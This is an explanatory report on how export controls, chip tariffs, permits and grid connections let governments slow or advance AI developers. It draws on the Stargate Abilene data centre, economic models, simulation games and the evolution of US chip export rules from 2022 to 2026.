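# Energy, permits, tariffs and export controls as government levers in AI competition

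## How governments can speed up or slow down an AI developer

An AI developer needs chips, electricity, a site to build on and, in most countries, hardware from abroad. Governments have some control over all four. They decide which chips may leave the country, what duty importers pay, whether a data centre or power plant can be built on a given site and, through the utilities they regulate, when a new customer can draw power from the grid. Since October 2022, when the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, governments, especially those of the United States and China, have openly used these powers with AI competition in mind.

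One claim about these levers is that they mainly slow actors who do not comply with a government and do little to advance those it favours. For chips, the first half of this claim is close to conventional wisdom. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes export controls as a way to slow geopolitical adversaries by denying them advanced computing. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, concludes in *Beyond Chips* that policymakers should expect controls to slow China's progress but not stop it. It cites the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls, which delayed its adversaries' acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. This precedent does not establish whether the controls also helped anyone on the American side move faster.

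Domestic institutions are another reason American measures might lean towards slowing AI developers down. Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the American system favours export controls run by the executive over large-scale industrial policy, while China's favours state-led investment. So if most American measures turn out to slow developers, that may partly reflect the tools an American president has available, rather than what government measures can do in general.

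### One data centre, four levers

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example of how these levers work. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, develops the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses them. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates the construction from satellite images, filings and company statements. It reports that land clearing began at the end of May 2024 and that the first building was running about sixteen months later. The table gives compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. IT power is the electricity that reaches the servers, excluding cooling and other overheads.

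| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

The last row is less certain than the one above it because Oracle confirmed six buildings in September, but Epoch AI inferred the final two from the pace of the earlier ones.

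An export control forbids sending an item abroad, or to a named party, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and it can refuse a licence, attach conditions or grant an exemption. If BIS refuses a licence, the buyer cannot legally get the chip at any price. Oracle could install chips at its data centre in Abilene, Texas, without an export licence. A Chinese company would find it harder to build a similar data centre, even in a third country, because the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in its May guidance. This lever is strong because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. According to the American Action Forum, Nvidia, Google and Amazon together accounted for 96 percent of global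 AI compute at the end of 2025.

The United States fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs, so a duty on imported chips can add a lot to the cost of a data centre. After a Commerce Department investigation, the president can impose a Section 232 tariff, which is a duty on national-security grounds, and choose its rate and exemptions. In January 2026 Donald Trump set a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips but exempted those bound for American data centres, including Abilene's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the hardware in a typical site at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a 25 percent duty on all of it would add $7.5 billion per gigawatt.

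State environmental agencies grant or refuse air permits, and cities and counties decide on land use and local tax breaks. These decisions mostly affect when a project can go ahead. In 2024 Abilene's developers obtained minor air permits, a kind common among dry cleaners, for ten gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Those permits need no public notice. The developers had to apply for a major permit, which involves environmental review and public comment, for 41 more turbines. Local governments can also block a site. The city of San Marcos denied a $1.5 billion data centre in February 2026 over water supply, according to *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026) in the property-news outlet The Real Deal. A developer can then look for another town, so even a refusal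 may only delay the project by months.

State and federal regulators set the rules under which utilities and grid operators study and queue requests for large grid connections. The utilities and operators can approve a request, delay it or make the customer pay for upgrades. These decisions mainly affect when a data center gets connected. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy-data firm Cleanview, reports that waits in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for a time. At Abilene, Crusoe connected to the Texas grid and also built 360 MW of gas turbines on site, which took thirteen months according to the dates in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) concludes that on-site gas and closed-loop cooling probably save time and raise cost. A rich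 developer can therefore pay for on-site power to avoid the wait, although it then needs an air permit for the turbines.

Congress may shorten some of these waits. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines and sent it to the House. A day later Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad but gave no details of how it would work, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026).

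OpenAI announced in April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that it had trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene. By Epoch AI's dating, only two of the site's eight buildings were running then, so a half-year delay at any earlier stage would have forced OpenAI to train the model later or somewhere else. Export controls apply again when a developer sells its model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces these controls from chips in 2022, to the weights of advanced models (the trained numbers that make up a model) in a January 2025 rule, and then to models themselves in June 2026. The government rescinded the 2025 rule before its main obligations took effect. In the June 2026 step, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, to get a licence before giving any foreigner its two newest models.

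How much any of these levers can do depends on which input is in shortest supply. A developer with no chips to install gains little from a quick permit, and a tariff exemption helps little if the servers would sit in a warehouse waiting for power.

### Who counts as non-compliant

People use "non-compliant" for three situations. One is that of a restricted foreign rival, which may have broken no rule. For example, a Chinese AI company needs a licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips because it is headquartered in China, regardless of its conduct.

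American policymakers are looking at whether a company called Megaspeed is evading export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of the chips may be going on to China, though this remains a suspicion. The same article covers a BIS rule of 16 November 2026 that requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

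The remaining case is a domestic developer that refuses its own government's conditions. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for American developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability so far. A laboratory that declined to take part would be non-compliant in this sense but would not have broken the law. Anthropic complied with the June order, so it is not an example on that basis.

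Each lever affects some developers much more than others. American permits, grid queues and import duties apply fully to a company in California but hardly affect one in Hangzhou, while chip export controls restrict the company in Hangzhou and hardly affect the one in California. Good evidence that chip controls slow Chinese laboratories would therefore be almost no help in judging whether the American government could make a laboratory comply by delaying its grid connection. Developers that evade a rule are slowed only when the government enforces it.

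### Exemptions as favours

A government can favour a developer by giving it money, moving it to the front of a queue, or restricting all developers and then exempting some. If two companies buy the same servers and both owe a 25 percent duty, for example, exempting one gives it a large cost advantage without a subsidy appearing in any budget.

Export rules can also favour some organisations over others. *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a scheme that lets data centres abroad receive controlled chips under one general authorisation if they pass a security review in advance, while their competitors need a licence for each transaction. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for one of the two models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends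 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026), which gave them access to a model that others had to do without.

It is less clear whether an exemption speeds up a developer. Trump's tariff proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), presented the exempt imports as a way to "accelerate AI innovation in the United States". But an exempt data centre pays what it would have paid without the tariff, so it has an advantage over companies that owe the duty but is no further along than it would have been anyway. An exemption can speed up a company only indirectly, most likely by making more chips available to it. If the restriction pushes other buyers out of the market, the exempt company may get chips that would otherwise have gone to them.

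### Slowing, advancing and the gap

Both effects are comparisons with what would have happened without the measure. Take a milestone, say the day a developer first runs a million H100-equivalents. The slowing effect, S, is the number of months by which the measure postpones that day for its target. The advancing effect, A, is the number of months by which the measure brings it forward for a favoured developer. If the target trails the favoured developer, then

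change in the gap = S + A.

Suppose the favoured developer's lead over the target would have been 6 months without the measure and is 14 months with it. The measure may have slowed the target by 8 months, sped up the favoured developer by 8 months, or slowed the target by 10 months and the favoured developer by 2. The last case is possible because controls can also hurt domestic companies, through compliance work and lost foreign sales. The lead is 14 months in all three cases. Researchers also can't observe the 6-month figure, so they have to estimate it from earlier trends or from similar companies that weren't subject to the measure.

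If a rule slows an AI developer, the developer's chip purchases, new capacity or model releases should fall below their earlier path after the rule takes effect, while those of comparable companies outside the rule do not. Model releases need not fall as much as chip purchases. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with export-compliant hardware and models that need less compute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

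If a government's favour speeds up a developer, the developer's sites should open sooner, or its hardware should cost less, than those of similar developers without the favour, and the difference should start when the favour does. A fast permit alone is not enough evidence of this. Texas regulators took about three weeks to approve 519 MW of gas generators for a data centre outside San Antonio, according to The Texas Tribune. That is very fast for a power plant of that size, but it sped up the developer only if chips were ready to use the power and the site would otherwise have had to wait for the permit.

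A gap in compute between two data centres doesn't show how much export controls have slowed a developer. In a comparison from November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the compute of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so Horinger is roughly 27 months behind. Export controls may well account for some of that lag, especially as Horinger runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. But the lag would be the same if Huawei had built what it planned and SpaceX had pulled ahead because of American capital and electricity. Huawei may also prefer to spread its chips over several sites, in which case comparing single sites exaggerates the gap.

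Private decisions also make it harder to isolate the effect of government levers. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then dropped the plan and sent the capacity elsewhere, while Microsoft took up a 900-megawatt site next door. These decisions could explain a shift in the two companies' capacity in Abilene alone without any government action.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles both halves of the claim.

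- **Economic models and simulation games** work out what follows from stated assumptions. In the games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), for instance, disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.
- **Rule texts** establish whom a measure binds, whom it exempts and on what conditions.
- **Firm statistics** allow a comparison between companies that a control hit and similar ones that it did not, which is the most direct way to estimate an effect.
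- **Chip estimates** give the stock of compute in a country or company, with wide margins where smuggling is involved.
- **Project records**, such as permits and satellite images, date each stage of construction but seldom reveal why a stage ran late. Epoch AI also cautions that actual cooling capacity, from which it infers a site's power, can be twice or half its model's estimate.
- **Trade data** record what crossed a border and at what declared value, though not who ended up using it.
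- **Single cases** can show the order of events and the way a lever works, and leave open how typical they are.

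## What economic models and simulation exercises predict

A data centre needs all of its inputs at once, and this is the main reason to expect governments to be better at slowing developers than at speeding them up. In the simplest model, a developer's capacity is the smallest of three quantities, each expressed as the gigawatts of data centre it would support:

capacity = min(chips, power, approved sites)

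The scarcest of the three inputs limits how much capacity a developer can run. For example, a developer with chips for 1.0 GW, power for 0.8 GW and sites for 1.2 GW can run only 0.8 GW, because it runs out of power first. The table shows its capacity if a government halves one input, or increases it by half, and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Input changed | Capacity after halving it | Capacity after adding half as much again |
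|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.5 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Power | 0.4 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Sites | 0.6 GW | 0.8 GW |

Halving any input cuts the developer's capacity, but only extra power raises it. The developer can't use all of the extra power because it has only enough chips for 1.0 GW.

Small restrictions may have no effect in this model because the developer owns more chips than it can power. An export control that left it with a tenth fewer chips would not slow it. To do so, a restriction would have to remove more than the surplus chips.

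The model also suggests that a government needs more coordination to speed up a project than to stop one. It can stop a project by withholding one essential input. To speed up a project, it has to supply the input that is limiting progress, and then whichever input runs short next. No single body in the United States controls all of these inputs.

### When one input can replace another

The minimum rule assumes that no input can stand in for another, which is too strict. Abilene's developers used gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid power. A company short of new chips can run a larger number of old ones, if it has the electricity, or put its engineers to work on models that need less compute. Economists often represent this kind of flexibility with a formula such as

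capacity = [(chips^r + power^r + sites^r) / 3]^(1/r)

where r measures how easily the inputs replace each other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula turns into the minimum rule. With the same starting quantities, and equal weights chosen only for illustration, the results are as follows.

| Substitution between inputs | Effect of halving chips | Effect of half as many chips again |
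|---|---|---|
| None (the minimum rule) | −38% | 0 |
| Weak (r = −1) | −24% | +12% |
| Moderate (r close to 0) | −21% | +14% |
| Perfect (r = 1) | −17% | +17% |

The loss is still twice the gain when inputs are weak substitutes, but the two are equal when inputs are perfect substitutes. Real data centres must fall between these cases, because extra land can't replace chips.

Substitution also takes time. A developer that loses its grid connection can do little about it in the first month, but it can install turbines within a year or so. The asymmetry should therefore be largest soon after a measure starts and shrink over the following years.

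Whole economies show a similar asymmetry. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), the economist David Baqaee argues that losing electricity would hurt an economy much more than gaining the same amount would help it. A first-order approximation misses this because it measures the effect of a small productivity change in an industry only by the industry's sales relative to GDP. It treats electricity production and Walmart as equally important to the United States, since each has sales of roughly 3 percent of GDP. In a model fitted to business cycles, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found that the effects this approximation omits magnify bad shocks and weaken good ones. Including them almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on output. The size of the asymmetry depended heavily on how quickly labour and capital could move between industries. These results support the general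 argument but don't show how large the asymmetry is for an AI developer.

### Where the denied chips go

The minimum rule describes one developer in isolation. If the world's supply of chips is fixed in the short term, chips denied to one buyer will go to another, so a refusal that slows one developer also speeds up another.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a 2024 chip one generation behind the company's best. BIS then required exporters to certify that such sales would not leave American customers with fewer chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues that new production for China displaces American orders if both need the same manufacturing input, that input is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have had it.

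IFP concludes that all of this very probably held in 2026. AI chips need advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that few companies can make. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity. All three large HBM makers had sold out their production for the year. The minimum rule applies here too, because extra memory yields no more chips without the capacity to package them.

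IFP estimates that if the supply of HBM is fixed, every 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because an H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight. Since the B200 is also much faster, American buyers would lose 1.7 units of processing power for each unit China gains. Refusing to make 100,000 H200s for China would therefore give American buyers the equivalent of 170,000 H200s. Counted in chips, refusing would advance the United States more than it would slow China, which is the opposite of what the minimum rule led us to expect.

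The comparison may give a different result when measured in months. An H200 has about the processing power of an H100, and Abilene added roughly 85,000 H100-equivalents a month between May and November 2026. A developer building at that pace would gain about two months if it received all of the freed capacity and could power it. The gain would be much smaller if the capacity were spread across every American developer. A Chinese laboratory that had counted on those 100,000 chips could easily lose more than two months, because it starts from a smaller stock and has fewer other places to buy chips.

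This kind of reallocation has already happened once in practice. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. It then reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's import approvals and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, for which American demand was strong. The Chinese government caused the delay, and Nvidia's other customers stood to benefit.

The argument is much weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some American customers might have bought the unsold chips at the $27,000 reportedly offered to Chinese buyers, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, but only Nvidia and its customers know. CNAS (2026), another Washington think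 tank, holds that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. That seems right for chips newly made in a year of shortage, but too sweeping for old stock.

Refusing chip exports to China could also help other buyers by keeping prices lower. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), the chip-analysis firm TechInsights expected Chinese demand to compete directly with Nvidia's existing customers, and said it might even let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover the 25 percent charge on its Chinese sales.

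The scarcity argument does not show which developer benefits. The freed chips go to the next buyer in line, who may not be anyone the government wants to favour, and they will not help that buyer if it is short of power.

### Raising a rival's costs or subsidising a champion

Competition economists have studied a similar problem among firms. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a dominant firm facing many small competitors. If the dominant firm can raise its competitors' costs, for example through a mandatory product standard that it already meets, they will cut their output. The dominant firm can then raise its price or take a larger share of the market. Unlike a price war, this need not cost it anything in the short run.

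The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. In their model, the fraction of the competitors' cost increase that reaches the price, if the dominant firm keeps its output the same, is

(1 − m)s / [(1 − m)s + d]

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, s is how strongly the competitors' supply responds to price, and d is how strongly customers' demand responds. With m = 0.6, s = 2 and d = 1, the fraction is 0.44, so a rule that adds $9 to the competitors' unit cost raises the price by $4. The dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than $4 to its own unit cost.

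For AI, this predicts that restricting some developers will bring the others more profit or more customers. They may not reach any technical milestone sooner, because that depends on whether they spend the money on compute and can find chips and power to buy.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) extends the model to firms that buy more of an input than they need so that their rivals have to pay more for it. Governments could produce the same result without intending to. If the supply of chips is fixed, a subsidy that helps one developer buy more chips leaves fewer for the rest.

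Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the older theory concerns costs that rise with output. Much of the cost of permits and grid studies, by contrast, does not depend on how much computing the site later does. Such costs are more likely to keep a small company from building at all than to make a large one build less.

In a 1985 model of strategic trade policy, James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a country can gain by subsidising its own firm against a foreign one. One firm from each country sells in a third market, and each chooses its output knowing that the other is doing the same. A subsidy leads the home firm to produce more. The foreign firm expects a lower price and produces less, so some of its profit moves to the home firm.

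A simple version of this model can also compare a subsidy with a restriction. If the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output and each firm's unit cost is 40, each firm sells 20 units. The table shows what happens if the home government raises the foreign firm's unit cost by 15 or pays its own firm a subsidy of 15 per unit. The last column assumes that the home firm can't produce more than 20 units, perhaps because it has no more electricity.

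| Measure | Home and foreign output, home firm free to expand | Home and foreign output, home firm limited to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Foreign firm's cost raised by 15 | 25 and 10 | 20 and 12.5 |
| Home firm subsidised by 15 | 30 and 15 | 20 and 20 |

If the home firm is free to expand, both measures open the same gap of 15 units. The restriction does so mostly by slowing the foreign firm, and the subsidy mostly by advancing the home firm. Government measures therefore have no general tendency to slow the foreign firm more than they advance the home firm. But if a shortage prevents the home firm from expanding, the restriction still slows the foreign firm while the subsidy changes neither firm's output.

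Retaliation can undo either measure. If both governments pay the subsidy, both firms sell 25 units and the gap disappears, although both produce more than before. This result assumes that firms compete over quantities. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that when firms compete over prices, the home country may do better by taxing its own exports.

### Denying chips or selling them

Both theories treat the rival's technology as given. The theory of induced innovation, which goes back to the economist John Hicks in 1932, instead holds that when an input becomes scarce or expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. A chip control should then slow its target less each year. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a possible example. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, it developed its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip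 made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier American rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article which argues that export controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to get more out of limited compute. Induced innovation alone would not have this effect, because a laboratory with plenty of chips could use the same methods on more hardware. Scarcity leaves a developer better off only if the developer would otherwise have missed those methods for a long time. And once a Chinese laboratory publishes an efficient method, its American competitors can adopt it too, so the method does not help close the gap. Only data from firms can show how strongly their innovation responds in practice.

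The other response is to make the scarce input at home. The controls appear to have led China to redouble its investment in chip design and manufacturing, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If China builds its own advanced chip industry, controls on American products will stop working as intended.

This possibility is the basis of the case for selling. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that switching from Nvidia's software platform to Huawei's causes expensive delays, because Nvidia's supports the programming frameworks that most AI developers use, while Huawei's natively supports Huawei's own. Developers who have switched may also not want to come back. Selling American chips would therefore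 keep Chinese laboratories dependent on them and deprive Huawei of customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was still arguing in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

The case for blocking chip sales to China rests on how much computing power they would immediately provide. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Those chips would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

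Much of this disagreement is about whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or short of manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia won't reduce its output, and American exports add to China's total. That appears to be the case in 2026, since Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, about eight times what IFP's estimate implies China could produce. The case for selling is stronger over a longer period, because keeping Nvidia out guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers, which makes it easier for them to raise money for new factories and improve their software.

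It also matters whether Beijing will let its companies stay dependent on American chips, which it has so far been reluctant to do. China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chips were taking over the home market. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* reports that few people ever expected American technology to become the standard in China, and argues that the United States will do better by moving faster than by trying to slow China down.

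In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Its interim chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China can depend on American chips only if both governments allow the sales and a company is willing to sell. This dependence gives the American government leverage only if it might one day cut off the supply, and a Chinese buyer who expects that has good reason to stockpile chips and support a domestic supplier.

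### What players chose in simulation exercises

Economic models require assumptions about how governments and firms behave, while in role-play exercises players make those decisions. The best-documented exercises on AI competition use Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players run states and AI companies racing to develop very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

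The lessons from the games come from the recollections of three people who facilitated them. They reported that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI and also made the situation between the players less stable. Players who ran American companies tended to want favourable regulation in return for coordinating with their government. If a domestic developer refuses a government's conditions, the government may therefore end up using favours to get it to agree, whether or not they speed up the company's work.

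*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier version of the game, which gives some idea of how it works. There are eight players, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn they negotiate, choose public and secret actions, and assign a limited supply of "talent" to research projects. They then roll one die for each unit of talent to see whether a project succeeds. Skilled people are the scarce resource, and there is no separate allowance for chips or electricity. In the freer games that preceded this version, the facilitator decided what each action achieved.

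Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people forecast decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out the two sides of a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the same position. But nothing in those experiments suggests that players or facilitators can estimate how many months a chip shortage would delay a new model. When a disruption slows AI in a game, the result partly reflects what the designers and facilitators already believed about chips.

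Games also lack a proper comparison. To estimate how much a disruption slows AI development, researchers would have to run the same game many times with and without it, keeping everything else the same. The Intelligence Rising study did not do this, and its results do not separate the effects of export controls from those of power, permits or tariffs.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Girven presents the series as evidence on how people reason when technology moves faster than they can understand it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants acted as advisers to the US president and learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They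 then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

Participants, who played presidential advisers, disagreed about what was holding AI companies back. They often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China supported measures to slow China or speed up American companies, while those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with Beijing. Participants thus readily proposed ways to help a favoured developer as well as ways to slow a rival. The exercise ended with recommendations, so it did not test whether these proposals would have worked. Looser energy rules would have had little time to help, because the gas turbines at Abilene took thirteen months to build,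 a month longer than China's whole programme in the scenario.

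## How US chip export rules work and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

A player in a simulation can cut off a rival's chips in one move, but the American government has needed a series of rules, because each has to specify which chips it covers, who may not have them, and what happens if a buyer gets them through another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly tightened these rules until January 2025, then alternated between loosening and tightening them. In November 2026 it restricted the rental of American chips abroad, which it had largely left unregulated.

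### Performance thresholds and redesigned chips

BIS controls chips by their performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same result. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

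BIS released the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. In effect, the rule required a licence to send China any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese buyers, an H100 with its link to other chips slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. Its TPP was the same, but the slower link meant it no longer needed a licence. The slower link is a handicap when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can partly work around it, as DeepSeek did.

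A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of link speed. It also added a lower tier starting at a TPP of 2,400 and a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine many small, fast chips that each fell below the TPP threshold.

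Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the lower tier. At that TPP, a chip needed a licence only if its density was 3.2 or higher, and the H20's was about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Licence for China under the 2022 thresholds | Licence for China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
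| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The second redesign weakened the chips sold to China much more than the first. An H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so a laboratory would need nearly seven times as many H20s to train the same model in the same time. But the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers users. The 2023 thresholds therefore slowed the training of models in China more than their everyday use.

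### Licences, listed companies and foreign factories

BIS reviews licence applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses, while under case-by-case review the applicant has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore make a control stricter or looser by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exporters may send controlled American items only under licence, often including items that other buyers in the same country can get freely. A listed company can try to avoid this by buying through a subsidiary, so in 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended this rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless renewed. The suspension was part of a trade truce with China, so the US government was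 willing to bargain with at least some of these controls.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, beyond the reach of ordinary American export rules. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. If a foreign factory uses certain American technology, software or equipment to make a controlled chip, the chip falls under American rules even if it never passes through the United States. Since almost every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, the rule covers controlled chips made in Taiwan whether Nvidia or a Chinese company designed them.

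The October 2022 rule also restricted Chinese advanced-chip factories' access to American equipment and help from American engineers, to make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to more equipment made outside the United States and added about 140 parties to the Entity List. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which both Huawei's and Nvidia's AI chips need. These controls probably matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, because without them Chinese manufacturers could buy the machines to make replacements for Nvidia's chips.

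### From worldwide quotas to H200 sales

By January 2025 the Biden administration had concluded that controls on China alone left it too many ways to get chips through other countries. Its AI Diffusion rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule's stated aim was to balance American technological leadership with protection against malicious actors.

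The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. American cloud companies could build abroad outside these quotas if they obtained a general authorisation, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. That condition limited how much they could build where electricity or land was cheaper.

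Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general deadline for complying with the rule. Just before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so companies never had to comply. The administration promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the old rule for another eighteen months.

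The government's policy on the H20 was just as unsettled. In April 2025 it notified Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence for China, without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock and supply commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. The control had begun as a security measure, but in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales in return for the licences.

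In December 2025, Trump decided to allow H200 sales, this time in return for a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products that companies wanted to sell.

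Exporters have to meet several conditions to qualify:

- Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users based in China or in several other countries, including Russia and Iran.
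- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample of the chips there before they leave.

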